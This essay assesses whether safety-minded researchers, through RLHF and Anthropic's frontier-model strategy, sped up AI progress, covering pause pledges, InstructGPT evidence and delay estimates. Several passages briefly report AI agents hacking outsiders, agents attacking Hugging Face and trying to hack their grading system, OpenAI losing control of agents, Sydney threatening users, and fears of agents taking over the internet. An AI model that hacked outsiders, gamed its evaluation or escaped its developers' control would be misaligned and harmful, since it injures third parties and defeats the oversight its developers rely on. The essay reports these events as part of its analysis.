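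Ngo declined, because he doesn't believe anyone can reliably tell what would have happened otherwise. He is more interested in how much people were rationalising, and he thinks it is easy to produce arguments that each seem solid on their own. He compared the situation to the years before the First World War, when each country's leaders may have had sensible-sounding reasons to arm. This is a good reason to distrust such arguments in general, but it doesn't identify the faulty step in Christiano's. Marks replied that the comparison fits people who want their own company to win, but not Christiano, who published his work on RLHF for everyone to use. Publishing does make it less likely that he was trying to give OpenAI an advantage, but it also made the method available to every other company that wanted to build a chatbot.

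## The case for building frontier models in order to make them safe

Christiano was defending a training method that any company could use. His arguments don't explain why people who fear advanced AI should run a company that competes to build it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is an early, detailed attempt to explain that, and Amodei has added to the case in later essays, most recently in November 2026.

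The case combines four arguments. Some safety problems appear only in frontier models, the most capable at a given time, so safety researchers need those models. Powerful AI is coming anyway, so careful people should be among its builders. A safety-minded company can set standards that its rivals copy. And governments listen to frontier companies in a way they don't listen to outside critics. Someone could accept any one of these arguments and reject the others. For example, someone who accepts only the first could propose that a government laboratory study frontier models without selling them.

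### Problems that appear only in large models

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that many of its most serious concerns might only arise in systems near human level. It also thought that some safety methods work only on large models. Its examples were debate and Constitutional AI, in which a model's judgments, based on written principles, replace much of the human feedback used in training. Anthropic expected that if future models were going to be very dangerous, only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of the danger. Renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers need to have a model in-house to examine its internal workings or retrain it.

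If making AI safe requires working on frontier models, research on small models should miss important problems, and safety methods should start to work as models get stronger. Some of the evidence fits these predictions. Christiano said that most of the research he hoped would follow RLHF seemed to start working only with models later than GPT-3. The failures that alarmed the field in 2026 involved AI agents carrying out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, which the models of 2021 were far too weak to do.

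But some of the research Anthropic cited did not need a frontier model. Several of its staff had found understandable components inside vision models before they joined, and had since found a mechanism in small language models that seems to explain much of how a model learns from examples in its prompt. Anthropic also planned to train deception and similar traits into small models, because those models would be too weak to do harm.

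In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. He wrote that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so slowing down to study their alignment felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, by contrast, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This reason for waiting for stronger models is awkward for the company's early history.

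This supports the claim that researchers need strong models. It also suggests that they learned rather little from the models of 2021 to 2023, when Anthropic was announcing that it was time to tackle alignment directly. A defender can answer that a company can't build the informative models without the staff, money and experience it gains from building earlier ones. That is true of a company, but alignment researchers could have waited for the informative models if other people were going to build them anyway. This is close to the objection that Christiano found most compelling against his own work.

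The argument also doesn't require a company to lead. Anthropic said it worried that too much caution would leave safety research "far behind the frontier". A company could avoid that while staying slightly behind the leaders, and for a time many people believed Anthropic planned to do so.

### Careful builders in a race that would happen anyway

Anthropic said in 2023 that it might prefer the transition to advanced AI to take centuries, but had to prepare for the outcomes it expected rather than the ones it hoped for. Amodei now also argues that declining to build AI either gives up its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically".

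The argument depends on a prediction that AI would have advanced about as fast without Anthropic. Nobody can test this, and the founders are not neutral judges of what was inevitable. As evidence that rapid progress would continue, Anthropic cited the scaling laws, which its founders had worked out, and GPT-3, which they had trained. Not all of the evidence was of their own making. Anthropic also cited a tenfold yearly growth in the computing power used for the largest models, a trend that some of the founders noticed in the mid-2010s. Still, because Anthropic became a leading competitor in the race it had forecast, the race isn't independent proof that the forecast was right.

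If the argument is right, Anthropic should also behave more carefully than whoever would have taken its place. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed reasons to doubt this, and Amodei replied with a list of his own. Zvi Mowshowitz goes through both lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on his AI blog. Amodei's list includes very aggressive filtering of requests about biology, a delay to a powerful model called Mythos, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices came at substantial cost, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. In a January 2026 essay, which Lockwood quotes, Amodei also mentioned the company's system cards, reports on each new model that often run to hundreds of pages and take effort the company could have spent on commercial advantage.

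Calvin's list includes Anthropic's letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude models hacked outsiders. Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked the letter back. Amodei has since acknowledged that incidents at Anthropic were similar to the worst one at OpenAI, though less severe.

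The Straits Times article *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic moved staff to security work in late 2026 and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is unclear from the total how many were serious. The report offers some support to both sides, because a less careful company might never have looked for these issues, but one that had put caution ahead of speed would have found more of them earlier.

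### The withheld Claude and the disputed promise

Anthropic's clearest early act of restraint was withholding the first Claude, which finished training in the spring of 2022. Releasing it then might have started the rush into chatbots up to about eight months before ChatGPT did in November. By waiting, the company also gave up the chance to be first in what became an enormous market.

It is less clear how much the delay achieved. OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, so Anthropic gave up the lead to a company its founders had left because they distrusted it. Anthropic also published much of what it knew about training such an assistant. OpenAI probably learned little from this, since it had already trained InstructGPT, but other companies could have learned more.

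How Anthropic classified its research helps explain why it withheld the model but published the method. The company said it generally didn't publish capabilities research, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". But it put RLHF in a category it called alignment capabilities, and admitted that techniques in this category are often economically valuable. It argued that RLHF counted as safety research because Constitutional AI and its work on debate would have been impossible without it. That may be so, but a rival could use the published techniques whatever Anthropic's reasons for developing them.

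Anthropic said in March 2023 that it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Under this policy, Anthropic never starts a race, but it stops holding back as soon as another developer does. Some people in the field wanted more restraint, and one had publicly begged the company's staff not to release Claude at all.

Anthropic did not promise in its 2023 statement never to push the frontier, though many people came to believe it had made such a promise. The company says in the statement that it keeps some research private because it does not want to speed up capabilities, and that it will be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It also says that it does capabilities research and exists in large part to study frontier systems. Critics reply that the company's leaders repeatedly gave early investors, staff and others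 the impression that Anthropic would release only second-best models.

In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it beat competing models on most common benchmarks. Critics took this as a broken promise and complained that the company never clearly acknowledged a change of policy. Defenders could say there was no written promise, and that a model somewhat better than GPT-4, by then a year old, hardly changed what was possible. Neither defense applies to people who say they relied on what they heard in private. If early supporters gave Anthropic money or joined it because they thought it would stay behind its competitors, the company benefited from that belief and had a duty to correct it.

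Two and a half years later, the company's public position had moved a long way from second best. After the White House published an accord on AI safety in September 2026, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place", in a comment included in Calvin's list. Amodei himself doesn't go quite that far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a safety-minded company can still influence its rivals without leading them, only less powerfully. He also admitted a real tension in his strategy, because "being ahead also accelerates the field".

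### The pledge to pause

In its 2023 statement, Anthropic said it would soon commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. It did so that September in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. This was a stronger guarantee than a reputation for caution, because it specified in advance when Anthropic would give up its position in the race.

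In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Calvin interprets the change as Anthropic abandoning its unilateral commitment to slow or stop when it can't show that the risks are under control.

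The change is consistent with the argument that powerful AI is coming anyway. If Anthropic stopped during a close race, its rivals might carry on, and it would lose its influence over them. But companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the pledge no longer applies when people most need it. Anthropic could have foreseen this problem in 2023, when it already expected competition to push companies towards deploying untrustworthy systems. People who joined because of the original pledge now depend on the company's judgment when the decision arises.

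Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it couldn't build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a review of the November essay, Mowshowitz objected that Amodei gives no reason to think he would notice if Anthropic couldn't. A commenter on *When AI builds itself* had suggested a more enforceable arrangement, in which Anthropic would let anyone who invested $100 billion within a week sue it for breaching or changing its scaling policy over the next five years. The commenter was partly joking, but the proposal addressed the weakness of a pledge that the company can rewrite whenever it becomes expensive.

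### Standards that rivals copy

Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", as distinct from a race to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He wants to show that responsible practices are compatible with commercial success and to use competition to spread them. Some of this is straightforward, since other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Anthropic also argued in 2023 that companies have a commercial reason to invest in alignment research if it makes models more valuable.

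Matuschak complained in notes on Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* that the company hadn't discussed its founders', funders' or employees' incentives, all of which would push it to accelerate. He also saw no explanation of why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety work.

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei answered the second complaint by describing how he recruits. Many candidates have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is his own recollection. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good, but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to help them get the job, which would mislead the other companies about what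 applicants want.

What rivals have published is better evidence. OpenAI released a framework comparable to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The timing doesn't prove that they copied Anthropic, because governments and outside researchers were also asking for such documents. The clearest case came in September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Sam Altman soon said that OpenAI would do the same.

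By December, companies were already falling short of that standard. Mowshowitz wrote that they were right to let evaluators in but were not giving them the full access promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Companies can also copy Anthropic's less admirable practices. Calvin says Anthropic was the first to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its scaling policy, and that this framework includes nothing binding about how the company uses models internally. Mowshowitz says Anthropic wrote it to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

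Rivals have been quickest to copy practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a policy or admitting an evaluator on terms they control. A real pause would require far more, and Anthropic no longer sets an example. Mowshowitz objects more broadly that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence as well as racing to the top, and encourages others to do both. He thinks this is a poor trade if even the best company's precautions are inadequate. Someone who thinks those precautions are nearly good enough would disagree.

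### A hearing with governments

If building frontier models gets officials to listen to a company, they should be consulting Anthropic and writing better rules as a result. Officials do consult it. Amodei testified to a Senate committee in 2023, and by 2026 congressional offices wanted to know what Anthropic's policy proposals would look like as a bill. Amodei counts the company's support for SB 53 and for restrictions on exporting advanced chips among the positions it took even though they put it at some disadvantage. He has also complained that politics can't keep up, comparing political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

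It is harder to say whether the advice has been good. In the autumn of 2026, somebody leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few of those offices. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law on AI safety. Mowshowitz reproduces a response from Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that Anthropic had always wanted Congress to override state law only in exchange for a very strong national standard. He pointed out that some members of Congress won't support a bill that leaves the states unconstrained, and promised to revise the wording.

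Mowshowitz replied that the draft was not a very strong standard. It would have allowed the Commerce Department to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, but critics thought it set an extremely high bar for doing so. He was also troubled that Anthropic had opened negotiations with terms he would have rejected even as a compromise. Anthropic used its access partly to argue for weaker rules than many safety advocates wanted, as it had when it opposed parts of SB 1047.

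In November, Amodei wrote that any federal law should set a minimum that states are free to exceed in most areas. He added that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm it causes. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both points. The public criticism may have contributed to Amodei's change in emphasis. If so, the critics influenced him without building a model.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

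In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking for the ability to slow AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, called it the most important open letter in years. The signatories warned that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, with hard-to-predict effects on the speed of progress. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. It is some evidence for Anthropic's view that it matters who works at these companies, because it is hard to dismiss so many of the people building the models as ignorant.

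In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Amodei wrote that he had become convinced companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the system grading their performance. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet.

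His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators continuing access like that of its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

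He wanted this without giving up the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also backed tighter limits on sending advanced chips to China and stronger protection against model theft.

Leaders of rival companies welcomed the proposal. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis also expressed support. Elon Musk supported the call, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. His alternative is much weaker, because Amodei was worried about what companies do with new models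 internally. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

Critics pointed to Amodei's own interest in a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition, preparing to sell shares to the public, and telling investors that it saw a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that every company observes tends to preserve the leader's position, which gives Amodei a selfish reason to propose one. That isn't a reason to think the proposal is wrong, and a trailing company that asked everyone to slow down would also be suspected of self-interest.

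In November, shortly after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published the sequel, which outlined a law. The law would require companies to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, let the authorities block unsafe models, and make embedded evaluators compulsory. Companies would also have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to develop its successors.

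Anthropic voluntarily adopted a version of the waiting period, but set it at 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommended for everyone. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" and reports that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that these staff include some of the leaders of capabilities research, and that Amodei presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

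Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the proposal as more detailed and more explicit about limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI. It also quotes Greg Casar, a member of Congress who wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and thinks slowing down is not enough. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would still oppose a pause that every relevant country joined.

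### Whether asking for a slowdown repays the earlier race

Ngo's main reply to Anthropic is that its founders helped create the danger they now offer to manage. In *What just happened?*, he says the company has a notable blind spot, at least in its public statements, about the big part that Amodei's "early racing on behalf of OpenAI" played in causing the problem Amodei says he is solving by racing for Anthropic. In its 2023 statement, for example, Anthropic credits its founding team with leading the effort to train GPT-3 and separately warns against letting safety-motivated research speed up dangerous technology, but does not connect the two.

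Defenders can accept that alignment researchers sped up AI and still argue that the result was worth it. In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause, and no leading company stopped. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a slowdown, and within days his main rival had promised to match part of it. On this view, the request was effective only because Anthropic had something to lose and its rivals had to take it seriously. Amodei says that the company's record "validates the overall strategy".

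The comparison is suggestive, but Anthropic's position was not the only thing that had changed. The Hugging Face attack had frightened people, AI systems were helping to build their successors, and employees across the industry had already asked for the ability to slow down. OpenAI had its own reasons to listen because it had just lost control of some of its agents. A similar appeal from Google DeepMind might have worked as well.

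Ngo also distrusts the general plan of racing now to slow down later. He compares arguments about one's marginal effect on AI to the reasoning of an investor who thinks the market is in a bubble but expects to sell before it bursts. Everyone else is making the same calculation, and each person who stays in makes the bubble bigger. The comparison fits Anthropic fairly well until September 2026, but less well afterwards, because Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was ahead and then delayed a model.

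The defenders still need a slowdown large enough to make up for the earlier acceleration. A six-week delay at one company doesn't delay the field by six weeks if its competitors keep training. A 14-day wait also has little effect on a process that was already improving Anthropic's models nearly twice as fast, according to METR, the non-profit now evaluating the company. A larger slowdown would have to come from the agreements and laws that Amodei is asking for. By December 2026, nobody had enacted his waiting period, and the American president had rejected the slowdown it was meant to enforce.

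## How much sooner AI advanced because of this work

Christiano's case for RLHF and Anthropic's case for building frontier models both depend on what would have happened without them. For ChatGPT, the questions are whether a chatbot trained in a simpler way, without RLHF, would have set off the same rush, and whether somebody else would have released something similar within months. If the answer to either is yes, the RLHF researchers bear little of the blame.

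### What the InstructGPT team compared

The best direct evidence on the first question came from the InstructGPT study, published eight months before ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank model outputs, choosing people who scored well on a test of spotting harmful text and allowing for different groups' preferences. The team trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, then had the contractors compare their outputs on prompts from customers whose data hadn't been in the training set.

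Plain GPT-3 did worst in these comparisons. It did better with a few worked examples before each prompt, and two of the researchers had each spent an hour trying to perfect those examples. Supervised fine-tuning on the contractors' answers improved it further, and RLHF on top of that gave the best results.

In *What just happened?*, Ngo cites the study's best-known finding against Christiano's view of supervised training, which is that labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ngo says the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning, but the GPT-3 in that comparison had not been fine-tuned on the contractors' data. If it had been, the result would go a long way towards settling the argument. The mistake may come from the team's main chart, which shows how often labellers preferred each model to the largest supervised one, though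 in the caption the team claims only that the small model beat GPT-3.

The famous result therefore measures supervised fine-tuning and RLHF together. To separate them, one has to look at models of the same size. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions, so there are five comparisons for the largest InstructGPT:

| Compared with | How often labellers preferred InstructGPT |
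|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85% (± 3) |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% (± 4) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the contractors' answers | 73% (± 2) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% (± 4) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% (± 4) |

InstructGPT's 73% win rate against the supervised model is the most relevant figure for Christiano's claim. That is a substantial lead, but the supervised model still won more than one comparison in four. Subtracting one win rate from another would not show how much each stage of training contributed, because InstructGPT beat the supervised model about as often as it beat GPT-3 with worked examples, even though the team ranked the supervised model as the better of the two.

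The supervised model also learned from less data, about 13,000 prompts, while InstructGPT learned from those and from rankings of answers to 33,000 roughly similar prompts. The comparison doesn't show how well the supervised model would have done if the contractors had spent their ranking time writing more and better answers, which is closer to what Christiano had in mind. The study also tested general instruction-following, and only 8.4% of the prompts in the ranking data were chat, so its results are an imperfect guide to chatbots.

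Ngo could have supported his point with the earlier summarisation project, in which a small model trained with human feedback did better than a supervised model about ten times its size. That result covers a single task, but it does compare RLHF with supervised fine-tuning.

GPT-3 did worse when trained on the FLAN or T0 datasets than on the contractors' answers, even though each dataset supplied about a million examples, far more than the contractors wrote. Ouyang and colleagues thought this was partly because such datasets favour tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and answering questions. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while brainstorming and open-ended writing made up about 57%. OpenAI knew this because it had customers, so some of InstructGPT's advantage over rival methods came from knowing what people would ask for. Any company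 with a popular service could have learned that.

### Whether other people shared the labellers' tastes

Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR, also objected to Ngo's use of the study. She told him that the result was probably overfit, because the model had been trained to please labellers and was then judged by labellers. Such training can teach a model the labellers' quirks without making it more useful to anyone else.

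The InstructGPT team had tested whether its method mostly captured the personal quirks of its labellers. It hired a second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data and hadn't taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labellers. The team also divided its labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the judgments of four and tested the predictions on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for the people whose judgments the reward model had learned from and 69.6% for the others. The drop should have been much larger if the method had mostly captured personal quirks.

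Most of the test prompts came from people who were already using an early version of InstructGPT, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The team also compared the models on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results hardly changed.

These tests don't rule out tastes that contractors in general share. The second group came from the same suppliers as the first, and both were judging answers to questions that other people had asked. Both groups might, for example, have favoured answers that looked thorough over answers that would have helped the customer. A weaker form of Barnes's objection therefore still holds. Ngo first replied that the objection didn't change his point much, since a hundredfold difference in size leaves plenty of room for error. When a reader pressed him, he accepted that overfitting could bring the number "a long way down".

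### Sydney, and later tests of supervised training

Comparing OpenAI's commercial models is a rougher test. Christiano relied on the modest difference he saw between text-davinci-002 and its RLHF-trained successor, text-davinci-003. But according to OpenAI's documentation, the supervised training for the older model used outputs that human reviewers had rated highly. Both models learned from human ratings, but only the newer one did so through reinforcement learning. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying training data between the two. The comparison is useful evidence that developers could achieve a lot with ratings and no reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show what a chatbot would have been like without ratings.

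The critics' favourite example is Bing's Sydney, which Microsoft released in February 2023. It threatened some users and declared its love to one of them. Ngo says that Sydney had no RLHF and treats its behaviour as a sign that RLHF was important in making ChatGPT pleasant to use. Habryka had gone further in 2023, calling Sydney "economically unviable" and predicting that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF.

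Neither Habryka nor Ngo cites an account from Microsoft of how it trained Sydney. Habryka was relying on a guess by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, and Ngo gives no source. Even if the guess is right, Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways. It used a newer model, it could search the web and so read news stories about its own behaviour, and Microsoft was in a hurry to release it. Microsoft's first remedy was to limit conversations to five exchanges, because Sydney tended to go wrong in long ones. Sydney shows what can happen when a company releases a chatbot before it is ready, but it is much weaker evidence about which training method Microsoft left out.

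Later experiments are better controlled, but their results point in different directions. In May 2023, a team at Meta working on a project called LIMA fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. In the team's tests, people liked the model's answers at least as much as text-davinci-003's 65% of the time. This supports Christiano, but the team chose its examples after ChatGPT's release, when people already knew what a good assistant sounded like.

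In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. When they changed the rules, models with supervised training did badly because they had tended to memorise their examples, while models trained with reinforcement learning did better. They scored answers by a fixed rule rather than human judgement, so the result has more to do with the reasoning models that came after ChatGPT than with ChatGPT itself.

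Christiano was probably wrong that imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF with the data OpenAI had in 2022. A 73% win rate is a real improvement over a supervised model that was already decent. But he may well have been right that a free chatbot with good supervised training would have astonished the public, and nobody has shown that ChatGPT needed RLHF to become popular. RLHF's most important commercial contribution may have been to keep the model from embarrassing OpenAI. That benefit is hard to measure from labellers' preferences, but what happened to some of OpenAI's competitors illustrates it.

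### Who "someone else" would have been

Ngo replies that the "someone else" was most likely Anthropic, with its unreleased Claude, or DeepMind, with Sparrow, where safety-minded researchers were making the same excuse. He calls this "a colossal coordination failure within the community".

He is right that the excuse fails for the group as a whole, but it can still be true for each member. If only OpenAI's team had held back, one of the other two would probably have released a similar product before long, unless Anthropic's caution had lasted. If every safety-minded researcher had held back, the effect would have depended on what everyone else was working on. An engineer deciding whether to take a job may reasonably care about the first case, but the second matters more for judging the field.

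Much of the groundwork came from outside alignment research. Language researchers at Google invented the Transformer, and Alec Radford's work on GPT-1 was not connected with safety. The idea of rewarding a model for pleasing people was not exclusive to Christiano's circle either. Ouyang and colleagues list earlier projects that used human feedback as a reward in dialogue, translation and story-writing, some from before 2019.

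Teams with no particular interest in alignment were also building large chatbots. In January 2020, Google announced Meena, which had 2.6 billion parameters, and Facebook followed in April with BlenderBot, whose largest version had 9.4 billion. Both came out before GPT-3, so GPT-3 can't have inspired them. In May 2021, Google announced LaMDA, which eventually had 137 billion parameters. Google trained it to predict human ratings of its own replies, then had it write several replies and choose the one with the best predicted rating. This is close to the cruder use of human judgment that Christiano expected others to settle on.

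These companies still failed to produce a ChatGPT. Google let the public try LaMDA only in a few restricted demonstrations, starting in August 2022. That same month, Meta released BlenderBot 3, which attracted attention mainly for insulting Mark Zuckerberg. In November, two weeks before ChatGPT, Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and withdrew it after three days because it generated false statements in a confident tone. Meta's experience supports Habryka's view of what had held earlier chatbots back.

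Character.AI is a better candidate for the missing competitor. Two of the researchers behind Meena and LaMDA left Google after it declined to release their work, and their new company opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022. The chatbot seems to have relied on prompting and on fine-tuning with role-play dialogue, though outsiders couldn't rule out some RLHF. It became popular with people who wanted to talk to fictional characters. It wasn't a general assistant and didn't cause a panic at Google, but it shows that people who weren't trying to solve alignment could release a capable chatbot to the public before OpenAI did.

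Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. That speed is good evidence that Google already had most of the technology. But Google had been unwilling to take the risk of releasing a chatbot until ChatGPT prompted it to, so the timing of Bard's release is little evidence of when Google would have acted without ChatGPT.

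What rivals had by 2022 is also only limited evidence of how AI would have advanced without any of the safety-minded researchers, because some of it was a response to GPT-3, which Amodei had pushed to scale up. An estimate of that scenario can't remove OpenAI's chatbot but keep every other company's large models. Meena and the first BlenderBot are more informative than LaMDA because they came out before GPT-3, and they were much smaller.

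Ngo argues more generally that the replacements would have been slow. He thinks people who reasoned clearly enough to take AGI seriously could produce far more progress than equally clever researchers who didn't, even when progress wasn't their goal. He remembers Jan Leike telling DeepMind's safety team in 2019 that AGI might be about six years away, when almost nobody else at the company except Shane Legg took that view seriously. Around 2018, Amodei had written a long document, never released, arguing that intelligence was largely a matter of computing power. People with these beliefs had a reason to bet on scaling that others lacked.

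Safety-minded researchers do seem to have been over-represented among the early believers in scaling. But Ngo's estimate that they could achieve orders of magnitude more goes well beyond his evidence. Sutskever believed in scaling too, and he had Radford's results to build on. Ngo also concedes that Amodei and Leike's forecasts were too aggressive, since they expected AGI by now.

### What happened when people held ideas back

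A few alignment researchers kept quiet about promising ideas, which gives some indication of how long other people take to catch up. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. According to *What just happened?*, a pseudonymous researcher called Janus knew about it more than a year before it became mainstream and didn't publicise it widely. Leo Gao says he was one of the main people who urged EleutherAI, an open research collective, not to publicise it. Google researchers published the technique in January 2022. Gao is now unsure whether staying quiet made any difference, or whether he would do it again.

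Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, tells a similar story. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed how language models were limited by having nowhere to work through a problem, as a person might on paper. They also discussed building software around a model to help it act on its own, which seemed an obvious step. They thought these were easy ways to advance capabilities, so they wrote nothing about them and went back to theory. Within two years, companies were selling models that reasoned at length before answering.

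In both cases the rest of the field needed at most one to two years to catch up. However, anybody with access to a model could test these ideas in an afternoon, and one of Ngo's readers pointed out that having an idea is a small part of making it succeed. RLHF needed paid labellers, a reward model and a lot of difficult engineering, so other researchers might have taken longer to develop it. On the other hand, Christiano's team had published its methods by 2020, and other companies still took a long time to use them.

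### Estimates of the total

Published estimates of the total effect run from a few days to a few years, largely because they measure different things.

| Estimate | Made by | What it covers | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few days | Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models | A guess at his share of AI progress |
| 1 to 4 weeks | Christiano | OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | A guess at the effect of extra investment and other changes |
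| 8 to 16 weeks | Habryka | OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | The same, with more weight on money aimed directly at AGI and on the race |
| At most 24 to 48 months | A reader of *What just happened?* | The whole AI safety community | A judgment that others were already scaling up |

The two middle estimates start from the $10 billion of extra investment that Habryka attributed to ChatGPT. Christiano guessed that a lasting rise of that size would bring AGI forward by a week or two, and that a rise lasting only a year would bring it forward by less than a week. Habryka guessed that money drawn in by ChatGPT would speed up AGI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment. Neither had data to determine the multiplier, and both wrote before most of the money arrived.

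The longest estimate, two to four years, comes from a reader who defended the field. The reader accepted that the safety community had sped up AI, but thought this was the most it could have done, because unrelated organisations had been moving towards bigger models since as early as 2012. The reader gave no calculation. The trend in computing power makes a speed-up of decades hard to believe, but we can't tell from it whether the right number is four years or six months.

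Ngo gives no figure. Another reader thanked him for making the case "in vibes" and hoped somebody would try to make it with numbers.

### A worked estimate

A simple way to start is to imagine that none of the safety-minded teams had released a chatbot, and to ask how much later the boom would have begun. Let p be the chance that no other company would have launched a comparable success within a year of November 2022, and let D be the length of the delay in that case. Ignoring shorter delays,

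expected delay = p × D.

Neither side has published values for p and D, so the values here only illustrate their positions. Someone who agrees with Christiano that people were bound to notice how good the models had become might choose 10% for p and 18 months for D, which gives 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 months. A critic who thinks Google would have stayed cautious and Meta would have kept stumbling might choose 60% and 36 months, which gives 0.6 × 36 = 21.6 months, 12 times as long.

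The formula flatters the defenders, however, because it counts a rival's launch within the year as no delay at all. If such a launch were equally likely at any point in the year, it would come six months late on average. The fuller version is

expected delay = p × D + (1 − p) × 6 months.

| Assumptions | p | D | Simple estimate | With shorter delays included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 10% | 18 months | 1.8 months | 7.2 months |
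| In between | 30% | 24 months | 7.2 months | 11.4 months |
| Critic | 60% | 36 months | 21.6 months | 24 months |

The two sides' estimates now differ by only about a factor of three. A defender could object that six months is too long, because GPT-4 would have impressed people when it came out in March 2023. But GPT-4 can't count as a rival's launch here, because it was OpenAI's model and many of the same people had helped make it possible.

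The rivals' record helps somewhat in estimating p. In the 34 months between Meena in January 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022, large companies outside the safety-minded group had big chatbots but produced no success comparable to ChatGPT's. From that record alone, a standard rule of thumb would put the chance of another 12 months without one at 34 / (34 + 12), or 74%, which is worse for the defenders than the critic's figure in the table. The true chance must have been lower, because the chatbots of 2022 were far better than those of 2020, and Character.AI had just shown that people would use one. But 10% still looks too low. A range of 30% to 50% fits the record better, and with a D of 24 months, that makes the expected delay between 11 and 15 months.

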